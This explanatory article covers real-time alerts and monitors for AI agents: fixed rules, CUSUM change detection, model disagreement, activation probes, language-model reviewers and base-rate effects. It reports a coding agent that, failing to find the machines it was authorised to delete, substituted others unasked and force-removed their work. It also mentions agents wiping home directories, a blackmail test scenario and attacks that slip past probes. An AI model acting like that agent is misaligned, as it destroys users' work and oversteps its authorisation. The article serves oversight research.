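# Real-time alerts about AI systems and the explanations that come with them

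## What an alert about an AI system is

An alert about an AI system is a message that software sends to a person when the system may have done something it should not have and the person may still be able to act on it. Factories, hospitals and computer operations teams have long relied on similar messages about machines. Alerts about AI have become a practical concern with the spread of agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, changing files and using other software. An agent can misread its instructions at any step, often while the person who gave them is doing something else. A useful alert therefore has to arrive quickly and explain what triggered it.

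OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report for a new family of models, describes a case from the company's internal use. A user authorised a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger computer), here called machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a section of the directory of machines, and did not find them. Without asking, it turned to machines 5, 6 and 7, where it killed the running processes and force-removed worktrees, which are working copies of a code project. Forced removal can discard uncommitted changes, meaning those not yet saved to the project's history. The agent later reported that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.

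To prevent the damage, an alert would have had to reach the user between the substitution and the first destructive command. It could have been a short message that the agent could not find machines 1, 2 and 3, had chosen 5, 6 and 7 instead, and was about to kill processes and remove files there, with instructions for stopping it. A few minutes later, the same message would have been less useful but could still have helped, since the agent might have finished with machine 5 and not yet started on machine 7. Once all three clean-ups were over, the user would have needed to know instead which files were missing and whether copies existed.

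The *monitored system* is the AI model or agent being monitored, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol. The *monitor* is the rule, statistic, classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) or second AI model used to check that system's behaviour and determine whether to raise an alert. OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal traffic, and the account of the virtual machines comes from that monitor's summary. A *deviation* is behaviour that goes beyond what the user asked for, goes beyond what the operator (the organisation that deploys the system) allows, or is unusual given the system's past behaviour. An *alert* is a message sent to a person when a monitor flags a deviation that may need a timely response. The *overseer* is the person who receives the alert and can investigate, stop or correct the monitored system.

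Overseeing an AI system takes more than receiving alerts about it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that people can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have the control to take it. One person may have the understanding and another the control. In the OpenAI case, the user knew which machines the instruction meant. A security team might have been able to freeze the agent within seconds, but could not have known from the commands alone that machine 5 was the wrong machine.

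### Alerts, logs, dashboards, approval requests and stops

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, have a strict definition of an alarm in the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) notes that insurers and regulators treat ISA-18.2 as generally accepted good engineering practice. exida's *Alarm Management*, a guide from an industrial safety consultancy, explains each part of the definition. An alarm is something a person can see or hear. It goes to the plant operator, who corresponds to the overseer of an AI system, so a notice meant to inform an engineer or a manager does not count. It indicates a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition, so a valve that has closed normally should not set one off. It also requires a timely response, so a condition should not be an alarm if the operator does not need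 to respond promptly.

That last requirement separates an alert from a log entry. Google's *Introduction* to its approach to running large computer services allows three kinds of monitoring output: alerts, which call for a person to act immediately; tickets, which call for action within days; and logs, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* uses "alert" more broadly, to include tickets and emails. The narrower sense fits the case of the virtual machines better. A log of the agent's commands would have recorded the removal of every worktree and helped the user work out afterwards what was missing, but it would not have prompted anyone to act while the removal was going on.

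A dashboard summarizes a system's main measurements, but it works only if someone is looking at it. Google says its teams avoid any arrangement in which a person has to "stare at a screen to watch for problems". In the OpenAI case, someone watching a dashboard might still have missed the problem, because a panel that counted busy machines would have shown three fewer than before, which is what the user expected.

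A request for approval comes before the action, holds it up until somebody answers, and doesn't depend on anything looking wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that under manual review, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. For the virtual machines, the question "machines 1, 2 and 3 are missing, shall I clean up 5, 6 and 7?" would have been better than any alert, because no work would yet have been at risk. Simply asking whether to run a deletion command would have helped much less, because the user had just authorised deletions and was waiting for one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, but approval fatigue, the habit of approving without paying close attention, would also lead to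 a high approval rate.

An automatic stop acts on the monitored system and need not involve a person. A stop after machine 5 would have protected the work on machine 6 even if the user had been asleep. But without a message, the user would have come back to a half-finished job and one damaged machine, with no idea why. Deployed products often combine stops with alerts. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can send alerts and halt a conversation. For some types of request, it only sends an alert. The review runs alongside the agent, so an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and a stop does not undo earlier actions. Even an alert about a successful block does not mean the agent has stopped, so OpenAI tells developers to check their own records.

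### Deviation from what?

The definition of a deviation involves comparing an agent's behaviour with the user's intention, with a rule, and with past behaviour. In the virtual-machine case, the agent plainly departed from the user's intention. Whether it also broke a rule or departed from its past behaviour depends on the rules in force and on what it had done before.

No monitor can observe an intention directly, so designers need a stand-in. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. That standard works well for destroyed files and less well for mistakes in the work itself that are easy to miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of people working with a coding agent, included a task in which the agent had to reconcile a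 member's charges into a running total. The researchers arranged for the agent's code to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The code deviated only from what the user had asked for, since it passed the checks supplied with the task, it broke no rule about what the agent might do, and writing code was the agent's ordinary activity.

An AI agent can break a rule with the user's full consent. Suppose an employee tells an agent to upload a customer file to an outside service that the employer has not approved, and the agent has done the same every Friday for a year. The upload is what the employee wanted and matches the agent's past behavior, so it is a deviation only because it breaks the employer's rule.

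Whether an action counts as a violation also depends on how the rule is worded. Nobody had forbidden the agent to touch machine 5. OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehaviour partly to the model interpreting instructions as allowing anything the user hasn't explicitly and unambiguously ruled out. The same commands would clearly violate a rule that permits deletion only on machines the user has named. Very broad permissions leave almost no rule to compare an action against. After the release of GPT-5.6, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a handful of cases in which the model accidentally wiped a user's entire home directory. The users hadn't asked for this, but they had switched on a full-access mode, so the permission settings didn't prevent it.

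Unusual behaviour is better treated as a reason for a closer check than as sufficient grounds for interrupting someone. In a variant of the original case, the agent finds machines 1, 2 and 3 and deletes them as instructed, but no agent has ever deleted a machine in that account. A monitor that compares each action with the record would flag the deletion, and the user would have nothing to correct. Google advises against ever alerting a person merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of very narrow components. The advice comes from running web services, but the reasoning also applies to agents, because people use them for new tasks all the time. A monitor that relies on past behaviour can also miss an agent that has overstepped its instructions from the first day, since overstepping looks normal in that agent's record.

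### Counting right and wrong alerts

A monitor can err in two directions. A *false alarm* is an alert raised when there was no deviation that needed a response. A *miss* is a deviation that needed a response and raised no alert, or whose alert somebody wrongly dismissed. Suppose that a monitor reviews 1,000 agent runs, and that 100 of them contain a deviation that needs a response. (The numbers are invented, with deviations far too common, to keep the arithmetic readable.)

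| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation that needed a response | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| No such deviation | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real deviations that raise an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern a real deviation, here 80 of 125, or 64%. People easily confuse the last two. In this example more than one in three alerts is false, not one in twenty as the 5% false alarm rate might suggest, because that rate is a share of harmless cases rather than of alerts.

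Recall doesn't account for the overseer's mistakes. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 real problems and the overseer wrongly dismisses 10 of those alerts, the monitor's recall is still 80%, but the number of missed problems rises from 20 to 30.

The monitor also cannot decide by itself which row a case belongs in, so a person has to. OpenAI states that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI's help page for users of its Astra models, asks them to compare the monitor's findings with what they intended, and to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether it should continue. The same clean-up of machine 5 might be a serious deviation for one user and a harmless shortcut for another who no longer needed that machine.

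### Why people need alerts at all

If users watched their agents closely, they could do without many alerts. OpenAI recommends that users supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. The most direct evidence on whether people do this comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). In July and August 2025, the three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, in video calls of about an hour. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, without giving a definition of oversight, and sorted the answers into themes.

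Developers oversaw agents by setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the results afterwards. They discussed review most. They rarely monitored in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Those who did tended to skim it. They usually noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run or a conversation with too many turns. One participant said that watching and critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Another found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

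Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the size of the tasks explains much of this. Their participants broke work into small pieces that an agent finished quickly and that were easy to check at the end. Waiting until the end to check would be riskier with longer tasks, but the interviews cannot show whether people would then watch the agent more. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers. Interviews also record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

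Other studies found more monitoring. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program in March 2026. It sorted them into four groups by performance and understanding, and the average time each group spent monitoring the agent as it worked ranged from 11% to 38% of the session. These figures may well be higher than in ordinary work, because the developers knew they were being recorded and may not have been reading the windows they had open. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, some participants stayed involved while the agent worked and others did not. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and only two wanted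 to hear from the agent solely when something risky or unexpected happened. For most of these users, then, alerts would supplement planned check-ins rather than replace them.

People can also miss a fault when they inspect the work. In the experiment with the refunds, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects, although in 65 of the 71 cases they had made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they had rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was therefore almost no guide to whether the code needed closer inspection.

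When the checks failed visibly, with a comment pointing to the problem, participants readily identified the faulty code. The comparison somewhat overstates how well alerts work, because participants could not hand in a task until its checks had passed, and most notifications are easier to ignore. The added vigilance also seems to have been brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

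## How a monitor detects a deviation

Developers use or are testing five kinds of trigger to alert an overseer to a deviation: fixed rules, statistical change detection, disagreement between independent models, probes on a model's internal activations, and a second language model that reads the transcript (the record of what the agent wrote, ran and received). They differ in cost, in which deviations they miss, and in how much information they give the overseer about why an alert went out.

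### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that someone writes in advance and software tests the same way every time. For the virtual machines, a suitable rule would raise an alert whenever the agent is about to remove something from a machine the user has not named. The software would compare the target of each command with the machines named in the instruction. The first command aimed at machine 5 would fail this comparison, and the alert could give the exact reason: the command targets machine 5, but the instruction lists only machines 1, 2 and 3.

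Such a comparison takes almost no compute to run but more effort to write, because the rule needs something definite to compare. An instruction to clean up "the machines from last week's test", for example, doesn't name the machines. An agent can also delete files through a script, and the command may show only the script's name.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested fixed checks on tasks in which an agent calls several tools and reports a total. One check recomputes the total from the figures that the tools returned. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Together they caught 96% of the failed runs and flagged none of the 63 good ones. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those same runs, which biases this result in their favour. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of the failures and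 flagged none of the 64 good runs.

That precision comes from testing for something narrow. Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It raised no alerts on 1,825 healthy runs, and its alerts on faulty runs almost always came within one step of the fault. But it caught only 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, 44% of those stuck in a loop, and none of the other failures Dubey introduced. If a tool returns a wrong price in the right format, all of these checks pass because the total still adds up. A rule could also have caught the ignored refunds in the coding experiment, but only if its author had thought to check for them.

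When a rule flags a deviation, the reason is short and exact, and it can be enough to act on. Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to an earlier step and had the agent try again. A plain retry fixed 16% of them, while a retry that included the name of the failed check fixed 45%. Adding the figures behind the finding brought no further gain (36%). However, these explanations went to AI models, and a person who did not follow the run may need more than the name of a check.

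### Statistical change detection

Some deviations show up only as many small signs, none of which would justify a rule. An agent whose commands fail a little more often than usual may be stuck, or may be working on the wrong thing. Change detection compares a measurement with its normal level and adds up the differences until chance is no longer a good explanation. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

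S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alert when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the standardised measurement at time t, meaning the measurement minus its normal average, divided by its standard deviation (the typical size of its fluctuations). S_t is a running total that starts at 0. The formula subtracts an allowance, k, at every step, so the total tends to fall back towards zero when fluctuations are ordinary. The "max" keeps the total from going negative. Without it, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero and delay the alert for a later problem. The threshold h sets how much evidence an alert requires.

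Bourazas (2026) explains in the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the size of the shift one wants to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h as common choices.

Suppose that an agent normally has 4 failed commands every ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the monitor uses k = 0.5 and h = 4. (The counts are invented.)

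| Ten-minute interval | Failed commands | z_t | Calculation | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.5 | 4.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 5.5 |

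The alert goes out in interval 7, when the total passes 4. A simpler monitor that fires when a single count is more than three standard deviations above normal would not have fired, because that would have taken more than 10 failed commands in one interval and the count never went above 8. With h at 5 instead of 4, the CUSUM alert would have come one interval later.

The calculation also estimates that the change began in the interval after the total was last at zero. Here that is interval 3, so the alert could report that failed commands have been above normal for about 50 minutes. The counts don't show whether anything is wrong, because an agent working through a difficult bug could produce the same ones.

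#### Average run length

The usual measure of a CUSUM monitor is its *average run length*, the average number of measurements before it raises an alert. The run length should be long while nothing has changed, because any alert is then false, and short after a real change, when it measures the delay in detection. Raising the threshold h increases the run length in both cases. The table uses thresholds that Bourazas lists for k = 0.5. The delays are for a shift of one standard deviation and were calculated from those thresholds with an approximate formula in the same lecture.

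| Threshold h | Average measurements until a false alarm | Approximate measurements until a real shift raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2.225 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 3.502 | 200 | 7.4 |
| 4.389 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 5.071 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

Going from the lowest threshold to the highest makes false alarms twenty times rarer and roughly doubles the delay. That is worthwhile if the longer delay is acceptable. With one measurement every ten minutes, the highest threshold would produce about one false alarm per agent each week. But a real shift would go unreported for an hour and three quarters, and the agent in OpenAI's case could have cleared all three machines long before then.

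The delay also depends on the size of the change. Knoth's *xcusum.arl*, the manual page for a statistics program, reproduces values published in 1982 for a monitor that detects both rises and falls, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. On average, the monitor raises a false alarm after 168 measurements. It detects a shift of half a standard deviation after an average of 26.6 measurements, a shift of one standard deviation after 8.38 and a shift of two after 3.34.

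A monitor can detect a deviation sooner if it takes measurements more often. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, to find where a made-up claim begins. Its version of CUSUM adds up a learned score. It took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the made-up claims it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false alarm rate.

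These run lengths are calculated for independent measurements, but an agent's measurements are rarely independent. For example, one failed command often leads to another. Bourazas shows that with a moderate positive correlation between neighbouring measurements, a monitor designed to give one false alarm per 200 measurements gives one per 38. The standard remedy is to predict each measurement from the preceding ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors.

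#### Change detection on agents

Dubey built a monitor for agents that uses a small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, to predict the next step from features such as the agent's wording, which tool it called and whether the call failed. The monitor keeps separate running totals for the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the tool use, because an average over all the features could hide a change in just one. It raises an alert when any total gets too high. The whole process takes less than a millisecond per step.

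The monitor worked best on changes in what agents did. Across nine collections of real runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in a loop. It also caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections with such cases. When Dubey gave the agent an irrelevant document, the monitor caught at most 20% of cases, because the agent went on working normally with the wrong material. A later version that also compared search results with the query did better. The monitor still had trouble with slow changes of goal, since each step was easy to predict from the one before.

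CUSUM also needs time to detect a fault, and an agent's run may end first. On AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs from another research group, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first fault. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests five change detectors on long conversations. It counts an alarm as an early warning only if it comes before the alarm on falling accuracy in the same conversation, and only if this holds across models without extra false alarms.

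Someone also has to establish what is normal for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, it raised alerts on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. Recalibrating on the new model largely fixed the ranking. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents can learn or drift after deployment, so even a correct baseline may not last. A company that changes its agent's model or tools every few weeks would have to collect healthy runs after each change before it could trust the alerts.

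### Disagreement between independent models

A monitor can also give the same input to several other models and compare their answers with the monitored system's. This method works without access to the system's internals or a known correct answer, but only for tasks on which agreement is easy to define.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at Stanford for software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals buy such software without being able to see how it works. The researchers trained five image-recognition networks of different designs on 18,370 scans from a public collection. Each network separately classifies each new scan as showing bleeding or not. The monitor then counts how many of the five results match the commercial detector's result.

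The team set the thresholds with advice from radiologists, using a different one for each possible answer. If the detector reported a bleed, the monitor issued a warning to have less confidence in the result when two or fewer of the five networks agreed. If the detector reported no bleed, the monitor issued the warning only when all five networks disagreed.

On 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed, the results before any threshold were as follows.

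| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If every disagreement had raised an alert, recall would have been 77% (454 of the detector's 592 errors) and precision 35% (454 of 1,302 alerts). The 138 scans in the top right are the most worrying, because a radiologist would have seen a wrong answer that all five networks agreed with. Fang and colleagues describe them as a small share of all scans, about 4%, but they make up 23% of the detector's errors. Most showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked much like one, such as a calcification, which led to the same error in the detector and the five networks.

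The five networks were not fully independent, because they all learned from the same public collection of scans. The commercial detector may have learned from some of those scans too, but its maker has not disclosed its training data. Adding networks helped up to about four or five, and adding training scans helped up to about 10,000. Neither would remove errors caused by an ambiguous scan.

The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are and whether the detector reported one. Fang and colleagues calculated the gain in accuracy assuming that a radiologist who reviews a flagged scan always reads it correctly. With bleeds in 5% of patients, warnings about positive results raised accuracy by 38% relative to the detector alone and led to needless reviews in 0.14% of cases. Warnings about negative results raised it by only 0.41%, with needless reviews in 1.4% of cases, because at that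 prevalence the detector's negative results were already 98% accurate. No radiologists took part in the test, and the real gain would be smaller if they sometimes overruled a correct warning.

Setting up such a monitor takes thousands of labelled examples for each task, and using it means running five extra models on every case. It can give little explanation for an alert beyond, for example, that three of the five other models disagree. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, agreement was higher when the bleed was large. This helps explain which scans cause trouble in general, but it does not show a radiologist where to look on a particular scan.

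For the virtual machines, a comparable monitor could give several models the user's instruction and the directory listing, and ask each what the agent should do next. If most answered that it should ask the user, the substitution would differ from the majority answer. Most of an agent's work is harder to compare, since two correct programs can look different. Models that all tend to interpret permissions broadly might also agree on machine 5.

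### Probes on a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each layer. The activations carry information about the text that the model uses to produce its next words. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the activations as input. The model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

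The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.2 give 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6. The probe then averages over all n tokens and adds a constant, b:

score = b + (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

where x_1 to x_n are the activations of the tokens, w is the list of weights, and w·x means multiplying and adding as above. A standard function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe fires if that number exceeds a threshold. Developers find w and b by collecting examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, running them through the model, and adjusting the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

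*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes now used in the public versions of Gemini. Linear probes did poorly on very long prompts. The researchers hid harmful requests in prompts that were mostly program code, often more than 900,000 tokens long, and the probe that averages across all tokens missed 99% of them. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request makes up one nine-thousandth of the average.

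Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average avoids the dilution, but in a long prompt, one of the many tokens may score high by chance. One probe of that kind missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens, gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and takes the highest window score. The table compares this design with the averaging probe and with two Gemini models given written instructions to classify the same prompts.

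| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The overall error reflects Google's priorities by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and there are many ordinary users.

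The selected probe was nearly as accurate as the prompted models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. Kramár and colleagues still paired it with a prompted model, Flash, because probes are fragile when the input differs from their training examples. Harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story got past the probe about twice as often as they got past Flash, though the probe did better on long prompts and on a set of known tricks for evading safeguards. The combined system allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. This is a form of *staged monitoring*, in which a cheap check passes uncertain cases to a slower and more careful one. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy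 is less certain than the saving.

An alert from such a probe can include a score and, with the window design, the highest-scoring passage, but the overseer cannot tell from these what is wrong with the passage. The Gemini probes classify what users ask for. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag the model's own behaviour partway through a response, as a monitor of agents would have to do.

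#### Reading an action before it happens

A probe that recognised a harmful action before the agent took it could trigger an alert in time to prevent the damage. Fomin, David and LeVi looked for this ability in three families of open models and reported three negative results in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

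A test on a Qwen coding model used a direction in its activations that perfectly distinguished a specially trained version of the model from the original. If the direction tracked a tendency to misbehave, the signal along it should have crossed its threshold when misbehaviour was coming. It did so in none of the 143 contexts examined just before the model's turn, and in none of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had begun for it.

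With Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on the last token of such unsafe openings. The prompt's subject area could be read from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of the six combinations of subject areas, a probe trained on one area gave no gain in another. Much of a probe's apparent ability to predict behaviour may therefore come from detecting the topic.

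The remaining test used Gemma 3 27B in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The researchers compared two versions of the scenario with the same opening and found that the activations were indistinguishable until the text first differed. Models of this type compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so identical openings must produce identical activations. If the later text determines whether the model blackmails anyone, no probe can detect this from the earlier activations.

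Fomin and colleagues present these as limited results about particular methods, and the results do not contradict Google's findings. A harmful request is already in the prompt when the Gemini probe runs, but an agent's action may depend on a tool result that has not yet arrived. In the virtual-machine case, a probe might have detected that the agent was about to delete something. The user had asked for deletions, so that alone would not have justified an alert.

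### A second language model as reviewer

A language-model reviewer can take the user's wording into account, so it is the most natural way to catch the substitution of machine 5 for machine 1. A developer writes instructions defining a deviation, and software sends them to the reviewing model with all or part of the transcript. The model replies with a verdict and often a reason, and the software extracts the verdict and decides whether to raise an alert. The prompted Gemini models in the Google study worked this way, with one fixed instruction and a yes-or-no answer.

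The reviewer's verdict depends first on what the developer gives it to read. In the virtual-machine case, a reviewer given only the commands would see an agent cleaning up three machines. If it also had the user's instruction, it could see that these were the wrong machines. The failed search in the directory would show that the agent had substituted them without asking. If the user had agreed in an earlier conversation that any idle machine could be removed, a reviewer without that conversation would raise a false alarm. However, the developer pays for every token the reviewer reads, and the reviewer can miss the one relevant line in a long transcript.

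Two AI reviewers can also disagree about the same text. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instruction and the same prompts, including legitimate security questions chosen to resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Flash flagged 14% of these harmless questions and Pro flagged 7%, but Pro missed more of the real short attacks, 16% compared with 9% for Flash. Pro evidently required stronger signs of bad intent to flag a prompt. The researchers tried eight other instructions and found no significant improvement, so better wording does not necessarily solve the problem.

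Some of the variation comes from the standard itself. OpenAI's level 3, for example, depends on what a reasonable user would expect and object to. People would disagree about borderline cases, and so do models. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so a second review of a borderline transcript may produce a different verdict.

A reviewer is the most expensive of the five triggers to run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the total cost. But a reviewer can explain its verdict in ordinary language, for example that the user named machines 1, 2 and 3 and the agent is removing files from machine 5. An overseer can check this explanation against the user's instruction in seconds, though a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

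A language-model judge can read a transcript and still miss many failures. For a simulation, Dubey first assumed that such a judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs. Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 different prompts, and it caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had moved away from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same collection.

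Dubey simulated a staged system in which the statistical monitor decided when to consult the judge. With the assumed accuracy, the system kept 82% of the detections that a judge at every step would have made, for about 8% of the calls, but with the measured accuracy it kept only 43%. Sending every statistical alert to this judge for confirmation would also discard most of the correct alerts about corrupted context. Letting either the monitor or the judge alert the overseer would keep those alerts, but the overseer would receive the false alarms of both.

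## Why most alerts about rare failures are false

A monitor that seldom makes mistakes can still send mostly false alarms if real deviations are rarer than its mistakes. Suppose that a company runs ten million agent sessions, and that 100 of them contain a deviation that needs a response. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad sessions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. (The figures are invented, and far better than those of the real language-model judge in Dubey's test.)

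| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation that needed a response | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No such deviation | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,095 | 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 alerts concern a real deviation, so precision is 0.94%. The overseer would read roughly 105 false alarms for each real case. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this low precision. The monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% correctly.

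### Bayes' rule applied to alerts

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to alerts, it gives precision from three quantities:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the *base rate*, meaning the share of all sessions that contain a real deviation, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of sessions that contain a real deviation and raise an alert, and the bottom is the share that raise an alert for any reason. With the company's figures, the top is 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.0000095 and the second term at the bottom is 0.99999 × 0.001 = 0.00099999. The result is again 0.94%.

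Before any alert, the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 0.95/0.001 = 950, and raises them to about 1 to 105. The alert is strong evidence, but bad sessions are so rare that the flagged session is still probably harmless. Overlooking the starting odds is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could raise only 95 false alarms in ten million sessions, a false alarm rate of about one in 105,000. Better recall would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 bad sessions at the old false alarm rate would have a precision of 0.99%. Whenever the false alarm rate is higher than the base rate, most alerts are false no matter how many bad sessions the monitor catches.

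### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computers for break-ins. The argument has these premises:

1. A small installation, with a few tens of workstations, writes about 1,000,000 log entries a day.
2. It suffers about two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten entries. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.
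3. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and can cope with only a few, especially if half of them are false.
4. Detectors flag some harmless activity, and they cannot easily push that share down to the level of the base rate.

Given the first two premises, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66% if it caught every intrusion and 58% if it caught 70% of them. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson treats ten log entries as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so at this rate the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

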